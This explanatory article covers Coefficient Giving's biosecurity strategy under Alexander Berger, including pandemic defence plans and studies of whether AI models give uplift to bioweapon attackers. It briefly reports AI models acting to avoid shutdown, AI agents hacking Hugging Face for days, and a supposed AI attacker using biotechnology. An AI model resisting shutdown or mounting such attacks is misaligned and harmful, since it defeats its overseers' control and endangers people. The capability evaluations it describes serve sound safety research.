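# Alexander Berger on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness as a catastrophic risk priority

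## Why does Berger's organisation fund biosecurity and AI safety under one heading?

Alexander Berger is chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder and adviser called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. By its own count, it has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The organisation supports work on malaria, farm animals, housing and scientific research. It also funds work on catastrophic risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and disease, which few other donors address. Its biosecurity and pandemic preparedness programme covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks.

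Berger joined GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, as a researcher in 2011. With Holden Karnofsky he helped to found GiveWell Labs, a project inside GiveWell that looked for giving opportunities beyond proven charities, and which became Open Philanthropy and separated from GiveWell in 2017. Berger recalled in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that he first led the choice of causes, especially in US policy, and then oversaw global health and wellbeing. He became co-CEO with Karnofsky in 2021 and sole CEO in July 2023. Karnofsky explained in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023) that he himself would work only on AI from then on.

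The organisation recommends grants but does not own the money. Berger stressed in his letter that Tuna and Moskovitz have the final say over their fortune, though he expected them to keep taking the organisation's advice seriously. Other donors have since joined them and, according to Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), supplied about 15 per cent of the funds the organisation raised or directed in 2024.

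From 2021, two chief executives each ran one side of the grantmaking. Berger took the Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW) portfolio. Karnofsky kept the other, which included both biosecurity and AI. It was then called Longtermism, after the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky wrote that Berger's side gave more weight to evidence and track record, measured its grants in years of healthy life or gains in wellbeing, and expected recognisable results within about ten years. The longtermist side judged grants by how much they raised the probability of a very long-lasting good future, and Karnofsky conceded that some of its key premises might stay unsettled for decades.

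### How pandemics fare on the three tests

Both sides of the organisation chose causes in the same way. It looks for problems that combine importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others do about them) and tractability (how far money can help).

The importance of biosecurity is easy to argue. COVID-19 caused tens of millions of excess deaths over five years and cost the world economy tens of trillions of dollars, and Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* treats that as far from the worst case.

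Neglectedness needs more argument, because governments do spend on disease and defence. When Open Philanthropy described an early biodefence grant, it acknowledged that the field received a lot of public money compared with many other potential catastrophes. But it argued in *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, an older page for the programme, that philanthropists gave relatively little and could play a part that governments do not. Claire Zabel, who worked on the programme, gave another reason in a 2017 talk. She said that most specialists studied much smaller events, and that discussing outbreaks with more than a million deaths had been rather taboo in the field until shortly before then. She attributed this partly to scarce funding, since small outbreaks are common and researchers who studied them could more easily show that their work was relevant. The field could therefore receive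 a good deal of public money while its worst cases got very little attention.

As for tractability, Coefficient Giving lists specific things its grants pay for, such as affordable respirators for essential workers, far-UVC light that disinfects shared rooms, genetic sequencing that can detect pathogens, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The effects of these grants are much harder to observe. A funder of bed nets can count malaria cases, but when a rare catastrophe does not happen, funders cannot tell whether their grants prevented it or they were lucky.

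### From pandemics to civilisational risk

Howie Lempel led the organisation's first work on global catastrophic risks in 2014. Open Philanthropy's investigation *Biosecurity* (2014) described the risks from engineered threats as likely to grow. In 2015 the organisation made a grant to the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, a group of former officials and experts who were reviewing US defences. It dates its biosecurity work from that year, when it also began funding work on AI risk.

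From the start, the stated reason for grouping biosecurity with AI safety was that a bad enough catastrophe might put civilisation on a permanently worse course or end it. GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) grouped pandemics and advanced AI with geoengineering and geomagnetic storms for this reason. Coefficient Giving records that a global catastrophic risk was defined as one "bad enough to change the very long-term trajectory of humanity", with examples ranging from a dramatic slowdown in the growth of living standards to extinction.

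A definition like that leaves out nearly every epidemic on record. In *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (2017), Jaime Yassif, who then worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy, concentrated on pandemics that could kill more than a hundred million people. She also allowed for other routes to a catastrophe on that scale, such as organisms or molecules that cause widespread damage to fertility. So many deaths, she argued, would probably set off failures in other systems that made the event worse. Zabel drew the line in a similar place. The event would have to kill or disable a larger share of humanity than either world war or the 1918 influenza did, which implies deaths in the hundreds of millions or billions. Ebola and Zika fell outside that definition, as did anthrax, which is terrible where someone releases it but does not spread from person to person.

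Zabel's best guess was that deliberate attacks posed the largest risk, followed by laboratory accidents, with natural outbreaks a distant third. She argued mainly from base rates. No natural disease has ended human civilisation, and she knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving a mammal species to extinction, so the chance of such a catastrophe in any one decade should be small. Modern medicine lowers it further. She also gave the case against her own view: travel now carries a disease everywhere, an interdependent economy may break more easily, and deliberate biological attacks have been rare as well. The last point is a serious objection, because the same base-rate argument would make deliberate attacks look like a small risk too. Her ranking therefore depends on a forecast that cheaper gene editing and DNA synthesis will put dangerous work within reach of more people. The forecast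 is reasonable, though we cannot confirm it from history, and the case for AI risk has rested on the same kind of reasoning.

### Where the likeness with AI ends

Berger's organisation funds biosecurity and AI safety under one heading because of the harm that pandemics and AI could each do to civilisation. The two have less in common as practical problems, and Zabel described the differences for an audience that knew AI better than biosecurity.

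Zabel thought biology was a smaller threat to the long-run future than AI. She also saw less upside in it, because a well-designed AI could greatly extend what people can do, whereas the best result in biosecurity is avoiding a catastrophe. If deliberate attack is the main worry in biology, most of the danger there comes from people who mean harm, while much of the danger in AI comes from people who mean well or are merely curious. Zabel pictured a few capable laboratories developing AI, but thought millions of people might eventually be able to do serious damage with biology. However, defenders in biology can reduce the risk without the cooperation of the people who create it, for example with vaccines or stockpiles.

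These differences affect what a grant can buy. AI safety grants often have to influence a handful of companies, while biosecurity grants can pay for equipment that protects people whoever made the pathogen. The organisation later acted on one of the differences, which is that AI has potential benefits and pandemics do not. *Updating the name of Open Philanthropy's AI program* announced that "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" would become "Navigating Transformative AI", partly so that the name would cover the benefits as well as the dangers.

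In 2021, when Berger ran the organisation's other portfolio, a podcast host described longtermism to him as a broad outlook that could support work on war, institutions or political values. Berger objected that the longtermists he knew worked on AI, biological risk and building up the community of people who cared about both. He recalled that the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk dropped steeply after those two risks. He said he got nervous when advocates were not "totally owning" how much their position depended on very specific views about AI and biorisk. Many people will agree that the future matters, but the funding depends on the claim that engineered pathogens are one of the two things most likely to ruin it, which far fewer will accept.

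Berger found it plausible that most of what matters ethically lies in the far future, and he was glad that Open Philanthropy funded work based on this idea on a large scale. But he doubted that the idea should govern action, because people may have little ability to reason about or steer distant effects, and he would not have staked everything on it.

### What the 2023 change of name altered

In early 2023, Berger still wrote of a "Longtermism portfolio" in his letter *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Later that year, with Berger in charge, Open Philanthropy renamed the portfolio Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR). He explained in a footnote to his March 2024 letter that AI risk and biorisk "aren't only 'long-term' issues" and that both could threaten the lives of many people in the near future.

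Staff had earlier said something close to the opposite. At EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, a program officer explained that Open Philanthropy worked on biosecurity as part of its effort to make the long-term future good, and that it helped people alive today mainly through other programmes. The fullest cost-effectiveness argument of those years also relied on the value of future generations. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) granted that the probability of human extinction from bioweapons might be low, but argued that reducing it could still be worth more than reducing smaller risks, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing. Andrew Snyder-Beattie now leads the biosecurity programme.

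Work on catastrophic risks can be justified by its benefits to people alive today. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a grant lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill a billion people by one in a thousand. The expected gain is a million lives, all of them people who already exist. Someone can accept this reasoning even if they give no weight to future generations or share Berger's doubt that anyone can steer the distant future.

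The near-term version needs stronger evidence, however. Even a very small probability of catastrophe can be enough to justify the work if every future generation is at stake, but if only people alive today count, the catastrophe has to be reasonably likely within their lifetimes. The footnote gives no estimate of that likelihood. Counting only the living, a disease that killed all eight billion people would also be just eight times as bad as one that killed a billion, whereas a longtermist would call it incomparably worse because nobody would be left to recover. The near-term case therefore supports work on very large pandemics in general, but gives less reason to single out the ones that could cause extinction.

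How much changed in practice is less certain. Berger wrote that the risks were not "only" long-term, so the older reason still applied alongside the newer one. His letter also kept a separate bar (the minimum expected good per dollar that a grant must offer) for the GCR portfolio, so pandemic grants still did not compete directly with bed nets. The name was not new either. Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* reported in 2017 on a "Global Catastrophic Risks portfolio" with biosecurity as one of its two main priorities. The organisation had returned to this label, which it once defined by humanity's long-term course, and given a new reason for using it.

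### Who ran biosecurity

Berger has had final responsibility for the programme only since 2023, and other people have always directed it. Karnofsky oversaw it as co-CEO. In early 2024, Berger's *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* named Lempel interim managing director for the whole GCR portfolio and noted that Zabel would continue to oversee the biosecurity team. Emily Oehlsen, who had succeeded Berger as head of GHW, took over biosecurity in mid-2024 but AI only in March 2025, so for some months different executives were responsible for the two. Coefficient Giving now lists Snyder-Beattie as managing director for biosecurity, with a team of ten.

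Berger had an earlier and more direct connection to pandemic research through the science team, which reported to him as head of GHW and had its own budget for the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* describes the team's interest in basic research, detection and treatments that would work against many kinds of pathogen. In 2022 the team joined the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations in Pandemic Antiviral Discovery, an initiative to find antiviral medicines before future outbreaks.

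Berger's published comments on biosecurity are still brief. In the March 2025 letter, he summarised the programme's year in two sentences, apart from a highlight about research on mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but wrote a long section on AI. Much of the detailed thinking about pathogens and defences comes from Zabel, Yassif, Snyder-Beattie and their colleagues, and Berger may not hold every view they have expressed.

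## After COVID-19, which pandemics did Berger think the money should target?

In 2021 Rob Wiblin interviewed Berger for the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and Open Philanthropy was its largest funder.) Berger said that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team had done some work on COVID-19 but focused mainly on preventing pandemics "ten or one hundred times worse". It gave lower priority to measures that would have helped against COVID but would fail on that larger scale. Berger was describing his colleagues' work, but he agreed with their choice.

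Berger said he would not be shocked if the science team had spent more than the biosecurity team on pandemic preparedness around COVID, though he had not checked the figures. Some COVID work grew out of grants unrelated to pandemics. Open Philanthropy had funded Waitlist Zero, which campaigned to allow compensation for living kidney donors. Waitlist Zero's founder used some of Open Philanthropy's money to start 1Day Sooner, which pressed for trials that would deliberately expose volunteers to the coronavirus to test vaccines.

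### Why public money for COVID could push a funder away from it

Wiblin replied that specialists disagreed about how much the two kinds of work overlap. Some thought preventing the worst pandemics required very different measures from controlling COVID. Others thought anything that helps control pandemics in general would also help against the worst ones.

Berger argued that even if the second group were right, a longtermist funder might still have reason not to fund COVID work. Suppose the vaccines and surveillance systems developed for COVID also reduce the risk of a far worse pandemic. After COVID, many other people want to pay for them, and their money makes extreme risk less neglected by reducing it as a side effect. A funder who cares mainly about extreme risk achieves little by adding to that spending, and does better to look for defences that matter only in the worst pandemics. The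 case for doing so is stronger the more COVID work helps against extreme pandemics.

In an invented example, shared defences, which are useful against both kinds of pandemic, receive $100 million a year. The next dollar spent on them removes two units of extreme risk, while the next dollar spent on specialised defences, useful only in the worst pandemics, removes one, so the funder chooses shared defences. Governments then add $900 million a year to shared defences. Berger explained in his 2024 letter that where the organisation lacks clear data, it assumes the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to a field's funding. On that assumption, the tenfold rise in funding for shared defences reduces the effect of the next dollar from two units to 0.2. The next dollar spent on specialised defences still removes one unit, five times as much.

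The result depends heavily on the overlap. If only $90 million of the new money helped against extreme pandemics, the next dollar for shared defences would remove about 1.05 units, and the funder would have little reason to move its money.

Berger thought the inference might be entirely correct, and that his colleagues had made the right decision given their concern for humanity's long-term future, which he shared. But he called the position controversial and worried that longtermists played this down when they described their work as ordinary pandemic preparedness. People who support pandemic preparedness because they lived through COVID may not expect a programme to give preventing another COVID a low priority.

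### Whether other funders stayed

Wiblin accepted that a funder might reasonably respond as Berger described. But he thought that someone who had never believed the worst pandemics needed unusual defences might look at the new work on genetic sequencing and mRNA vaccines, expect it to succeed, and conclude that the risk of extinction was now far lower. If, in the invented example, the public money halves the chance that any extreme pandemic ends in extinction, a dollar for specialised defences would remove half a unit. That is still more than 0.2, but biosecurity as a whole has become a weaker cause, and the funder might do better to switch to another risk.

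Berger's argument also assumes that the new spending will last. He said that the world was "already getting its act together" on COVID-like pandemics, but gave no spending figures. If governments in the example later cut their extra $900 million to $50 million, the next dollar for shared defences would remove 1.33 units, making shared defences the better buy again. A funder who moved away from them in 2021 would have to keep checking whether governments had kept up the new spending.

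Snyder-Beattie, the head of the biosecurity programme, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a US government agency had paid for research on better masks, but that he knew of no large government order for the type he favoured, apart from one by the Department of Defense. He also thought that fewer than 100 people in the world worked full time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. Private funding was also unsteady. Hear This Idea (2022), a podcast, reported that the Amsterdam adviser Effective Giving had allocated more than $30 million in 2021, mainly to biosecurity. But late in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of pandemic prevention, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. This suggests that worst-case work stayed neglected, as Berger expected. It is much weaker evidence about total public spending on pandemics, which his argument for leaving the shared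 defences to others depends on.

Another remark in Berger's 80,000 Hours interview is in tension with the crowding argument. He said he was "pretty sympathetic" to the view that a defence nobody uses every day will not help in a catastrophe. He was discussing metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can find a pathogen that nobody was looking for. A funder can at least observe whether laboratories use the sequencers for everyday diagnosis, whereas equipment that matters only in the worst pandemic sits unused for years. Berger did not try to reconcile the two ideas. A funder who accepted both would look for tools that have everyday uses but that few others pay for.

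### The danger of drawing attention

Berger also worried that longtermists had thought too little about whether their work could do harm. If destroying is much easier than protecting, publicising man-made risks could be dangerous even when everyone who does it means well. He imagined that one in every thousand people who think about humanity's vast future decides to prevent it, and that ending it is a thousand times easier than saving it. That one person would then roughly cancel out the work of all the others. He mentioned the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that concern about AI risk had helped to bring about the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, though he did not vouch for it. He applied the worry to biology only briefly, saying that talking a lot about biorisk "could turn out to be a really bad idea".

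Snyder-Beattie's team ran into this problem when it studied threats to agriculture, because a list of ways to attack crops might have helped an attacker. So the team asked a researcher to assume that every crop died at the worst point in the harvest cycle and none ever grew again, and to work out how many people could survive. The researcher concluded that the United States could feed its population for 500 years on bacteria grown on natural gas, after an investment that Snyder-Beattie later put at about $500 billion. The team could then give agriculture a lower priority without anyone describing an attack.

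Scientists chose to speak publicly about mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise molecules by shape, so they might fail to detect it. It could feed on the nutrients in blood that have no handedness. It might infect animals and plants as well as people, and persist in soil and dust. Snyder-Beattie put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent if someone made and released one, though not necessarily above 80.

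In December 2024 more than 30 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* with a 300-page technical report. Berger listed it among the year's highlights because the organisation had funded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which worked with the scientists. Snyder-Beattie said that most of the researchers who had once hoped to build mirror bacteria now led the effort to establish a taboo against it. He had thought there was a 1 to 2 per cent chance that mirror bacteria would cause human extinction, and he guessed that the warning had cut this by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25 per cent. That is the low end of the range his figures imply, and the high end is 1 per cent.

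Publicity was probably less dangerous here than Berger's example suggests. Snyder-Beattie cited an estimate of about $500 million to make a mirror bacterium, and the work would need exceptional scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, spent about $3 million a year on chemical and biological weapons. When the warning appeared, almost everyone who could have built the organism was a scientist who might be persuaded not to. That may change, because harmless research on mirror molecules could make the final steps cheaper. Scientists are still debating which components they should refuse to make.

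The warning also fits the crowding argument, since nobody preparing for another COVID would have paid for it. Far-UVC light fits that argument less closely, because disinfecting the air in shared rooms would also work against ordinary infections. Berger reported in one sentence of his 2024 letter that the biosecurity team had asked for information on using far-UVC to reduce transmission. Two years after that request, Snyder-Beattie wanted more studies and wider use, but he doubted that anyone could install it everywhere within two years and treated it as a longer-term project.

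### A plan for when prevention fails

Most of the biosecurity budget goes to prevention, such as better screening of DNA orders, but Snyder-Beattie's best-known proposal is a backup. He described it in the 2025 interview and in *The Four Pillars*, which draws on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder. Defenders cannot list every pathogen an attacker might design, but any pathogen has to enter a human body to do harm. The plan therefore relies first on physical barriers and early warning, to keep power, water and research going while scientists develop a treatment. Snyder-Beattie thought its first three parts might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

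An elastomeric respirator is a reusable rubber or silicone mask with replaceable filters. It typically removes at least 99 per cent of incoming particles, a hundredfold reduction. If it also filters exhaled air, two people wearing them reduce the particles passing between them ten-thousandfold, which Snyder-Beattie believes would stop even measles. The filters last about six months in use, and tests suggest the mask lasts 20 years in storage.

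Between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep essential services running, according to different estimates. Snyder-Beattie proposed stockpiling 30 million masks for less than $500 million, or under $17 each, though he put the current price at up to $50. At $50, the masks alone would cost $1.5 billion, more than his budget for all three parts. He was reasonably confident of getting the price down to $10, and some overseas manufacturers claimed to make them for less than $5.

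Beards also spoil the masks' seal, condensation builds up inside, and Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one for a full working week. He expects people to wear them properly if infection means certain death. That is plausible, but they may be less careful with a disease that kills one person in twenty. Mirror bacteria would be harder to keep out because people could also catch them from soil and dust, without the second hundredfold reduction that comes from the source of infection wearing a mask.

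**Protected buildings.** People have to take off their masks to eat and sleep. If the pathogen spread only between people, isolation would usually be enough. If it were in the environment, buildings would need much stronger protection, so Snyder-Beattie looked for ways to provide it with materials that are already plentiful. Glycol vapours, which theatres use in fog machines, kill airborne microbes by damaging their membranes and drying them out. Furnace fans in about 60 per cent of US houses could push air through a fine filter, and the slightly higher pressure indoors would keep unfiltered air from leaking in. People could make a surface disinfectant at home by running an electric current through salt water.

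He wanted to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on testing these methods and writing a guide, so that ordinary people could convert a building within two weeks. He aimed to cut pathogens in the building by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. This is the least developed part of the plan. Experiments in the 1940s found that glycol vapour could achieve roughly a 10,000-fold reduction, but Snyder-Beattie expected only about 30-fold in a real building, where air moves in and out. Filtration would have to make up the difference, and in 2025 nobody was working full time on either method.

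**Detection.** A pathogen that spreads for years before it causes serious symptoms, as HIV does, could infect most of the world before anyone took precautions. Snyder-Beattie and Alley had already included an early detection centre in a list of longtermist biosecurity projects. The later plan relies on metagenomic sequencing. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a grantee, uses this method on wastewater from more than 20 sites in the United States. The target is to detect any new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1 per cent of people, for less than about $100 million a year. If infections doubled every three days, that would leave about four weeks before half the population had caught it.

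When Snyder-Beattie spoke in 2025, the observatory hoped to reach 1 per cent by the end of the year, which would leave about 17 days. Detecting an outbreak when a tenth as many people are infected takes roughly ten times as much sequencing, so earlier warning quickly becomes expensive. This part meets Berger's demand for everyday use better than the other three. In one Missouri city, the observatory found influenza C, which doctors seldom test for, at about the same level as influenza A.

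Medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs would eventually have to end the emergency, but Snyder-Beattie did not trust them to arrive in time. Vaccine developers have set a goal of 100 days, and he noted that the omicron variant of COVID infected something like 80 per cent of China's population in six weeks. An attacker could also design a pathogen to defeat vaccines and drugs. Researchers in Australia once added a single gene to mousepox, and the modified virus killed even vaccinated mice. In the long run he expects defenders to win, because anything that copies itself has moving parts that some molecule can jam. He gave no budget or date for medical countermeasures, and did not think anyone could build such a system within two and a half years.

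Other disasters could undo all four defences. The Soviet Union planned to use biological weapons after a nuclear attack, and Snyder-Beattie conceded that his plan would be hard to carry out if a war had already destroyed the infrastructure it depends on.

The plan also departs from Berger's crowding argument. Snyder-Beattie chose barriers because they should work against almost any pathogen, so his team included many defences that, by Berger's argument, could be left to others. Respirators, sequencing and faster vaccines would all have helped against COVID, and only some of the building measures are specific to the worst pandemics. The two views are compatible if governments are not buying the equipment, which seems to have been the case for respirators.

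### How likely the worst case is

Snyder-Beattie put the chance of a biological catastrophe that threatens human survival at 1 to 3 per cent, and Wiblin gave the period as "in our lifetimes". For comparison, Snyder-Beattie cited a Center for Global Development estimate that a pandemic at least as bad as COVID has about an even chance of occurring within 25 years. He did not show how he reached his own figure, so we should read it as the judgement of an informed person who also raises money and recruits staff to work on the problem.

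It does give the likelihood that was missing when Berger argued in 2024 that biorisk matters for people alive today. A 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even if the true risk were a tenth of that, the expected toll would be 8 million, the same as for a 50 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills 16 million. Someone who gives no weight to future generations could therefore still put the worst pandemics first, provided that money can reduce the two risks about equally well, which nobody has shown.

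### Berger's praise for the work

Berger has not published an assessment of the plan's costs or of the extinction estimate. But in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he cited Snyder-Beattie as an example of someone who takes full responsibility for a problem. He wrote that Snyder-Beattie had worked to reduce the risk of worst-case pandemics "with unusual and impressive dedication and purpose". He also mentioned the work on mirror bacteria and the four-part plan, and directed readers to the interview.

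His reasons for the praise differ from his 2021 crowding argument, which was about finding the best use of the next dollar given what other people already fund. In the 2026 letter Berger wrote that the organisation had long worked this way, and that with larger budgets it needed to pay more attention to ambitious goals. Snyder-Beattie had started from a whole problem and asked what it would take to solve it. Berger also saw a danger that funders who work like this come to think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". The respirator project runs that risk, since Snyder-Beattie's team proposed the idea, was setting up a nonprofit to carry it out and was helping to recruit its staff.

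## How does AI change biological risk in Berger's account, and does the evidence support him?

Berger praised the four-part defence plan in a letter that focused heavily on AI, but did not explain there how AI might make an engineered pandemic more likely. He has published only a few sentences on that question, in 2024 and 2025, and in most of them he reported other people's findings.

The earliest is a footnote to his March 2024 letter. Journalists had begun to ask whether Open Philanthropy had too much influence over the debate on AI risk, and Berger replied that its grantees disagreed profoundly with one another. He cited, as an example, two papers by groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. One group had found that language models, the systems behind chatbots, could help people with little training develop new pathogens. The other, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute,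 had reported that the models available at the time did not increase the risk of a biological attack. Although the researchers had studied somewhat different conditions, Berger thought their results pointed in opposite directions, and he did not say which he believed.

A year later Berger noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both just described their models as "approaching risk thresholds for aiding in biological weapon design". Such a threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will need stronger safeguards. Berger mentioned the companies' statements in his discussion of AI progress, next to evidence that models sometimes act to avoid being switched off, but not in his update on the biosecurity programme.

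Berger came closest to a prediction of his own in November 2025, in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), which ends with first-person thanks that are presumably his. The essay warned that advances in synthetic biology "will increase the risk of novel bioweapons", but added that ambitious efforts to improve detection and response were "there for the taking". The next sentence presents AI as a separate source of danger, and the essay does not connect the two. Smith (2026) asked Berger about AI safety in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, but biosecurity does not come up in the edited transcript.

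### Two routes to an AI-enabled attack

The biosecurity team has been much more explicit. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, the team invited projects that would keep "terrorists, states, or AI agents" from acquiring powerful biological weapons. In a shorter announcement, it described two ways AI could increase the risk to humanity's survival. AI could make it easier for malicious people to acquire a new biological weapon, and more capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways.

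Snyder-Beattie had raised the possibility of an AI attacker with 80,000 Hours in 2025, while admitting that it "sounds a bit more sci-fi". He said one could imagine an AI system willing to gamble on very risky strategies. The evidence for this possibility is indirect. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a hub for software developers. The incident makes it more plausible that AI systems could sustain a harmful operation, but it did not involve laboratory work.

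The two routes call for partly different defences. A company can hinder a human attacker by training its model to refuse dangerous requests or by checking who its customers are. Neither measure would do much against an AI system pursuing a harmful plan of its own. Respirators and the screening of DNA orders could help against both kinds of attacker.

Some people who worry about AI turning against humanity think biological defence is pointless, because such an AI could easily make many different pandemic viruses. Wiblin put this objection to Richard Moulange, an AI policy specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who disagreed. The objection is strongest if the AI is so capable that no obstacle could stop it. A weaker system might still need people, equipment and several attempts, and defences could stop it.

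### Tests paid for by the AI programme

Berger reported in 2025 that the technical AI safety team had spent roughly $25 million on better tests of AI agents. The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of these tests to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or creating pandemics. This money came from the AI programme, while the biosecurity programme's grants came to $30 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Berger did not say how much of the $25 million concerned biology, but the $30 million leaves out at least some of what the organisation spent on biological risk.

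The overlap is clearer in a much smaller grant. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $37,000 for SecureBio to study how groups of experts score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio had developed. The grant record, copied in Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*, lists the grant under AI risk, although every question on the test is about viruses.

Test-takers read about an experiment that has gone wrong and must work out why. Moulange told Wiblin in January 2026 that virologists scored 22 per cent on questions in their own areas of expertise, while the best AI model of early 2025 scored about 45 per cent. Teams of experts scored about 40 per cent. Many specialists had argued that amateurs could not make biological weapons because so much laboratory skill comes from practice, not books. The scores weaken that argument because diagnosing failed experiments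 is part of the skill, but someone who gets good advice still has to carry out the experiment.

### What happened when beginners tried

Researchers call the extra ability that AI gives an attacker "uplift", measured against what the same person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. The RAND study in Berger's footnote measured uplift only at the planning stage. According to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), teams of experts played malicious groups without state backing. Walsh (2024) reported that RAND and OpenAI, in separate studies, had both concluded that a chatbot gave people no advantage in planning to misuse biology. RAND (2024) recommended that any future study include more models and more researchers to make it more sensitive. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

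*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks modelled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, none of which involved a dangerous pathogen. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

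The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that AI would roughly double that share, and a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters expected about the same.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
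| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

AI seems to have helped with parts of the work. In growing human cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

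The participants' experience suggests why the gain was so modest. The models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and a beginner would struggle to notice these errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The result is good evidence against a very large benefit for beginners in mid-2025, but it does not rule out a doubling of the odds.

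The trial also differed from a real attack in ways that could make its result overstate or understate the risk. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to join the steps into one continuous project. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. One of the trial's two senior authors, Luca Righetti, had been a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, where he argued that tests of dangerous capabilities should be harder.

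### Why skilled users and later models matter more

Moulange thought the field had paid too much attention to beginners, partly because undergraduates are cheap and plentiful test subjects. In his view, AI most helps people with intermediate expertise, such as someone with a relevant PhD. Wiblin pictured this as an S-shaped curve, with the chance of success plotted against expertise. Trials of beginners measure the flat lower end of that curve. As an invented example, good advice might raise a beginner's chance from 1 to 2 per cent, a trained biologist's from 30 to 60 per cent, and a leading expert's from 95 to 97 per cent.

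The laboratory trial fits this picture. More than half the participants could grow cells without AI, which put them in the middle of the curve for that task, and AI helped most clearly there. It made no visible difference on the full sequence, where hardly anyone succeeded. One task in one trial could be a coincidence, but Moulange also described studies by Anthropic of people with PhDs using three models released in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them little help, Claude Opus 4 gave them a meaningful amount, and with Claude Opus 4.5 they came close to a limit the company had set in advance.

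Anthropic had by then acted on the warning that Berger passed on in March 2025. When it released Claude Opus 4 that May, it added stronger protections, which it called a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Claude Opus 4 was also one of the models that beginners used in the laboratory trial, where they gained little. Hong's team was testing whether it could detect a danger, so its result does not contradict Anthropic's decision, which rested on being unable to rule one out.

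Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that already exist in some form and could do catastrophic damage. The higher threshold is whether a model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design new weapons. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

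Whether a model crosses the higher threshold has become a close call. Anthropic described its decision on an earlier model, Mythos 5, as much less clear than previous ones, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are also a company's judgments of its own products. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also placed below the higher threshold. It noted that Anthropic relied on labour-intensive evaluations, and said it knew of no new automated test for that threshold since May 2026.

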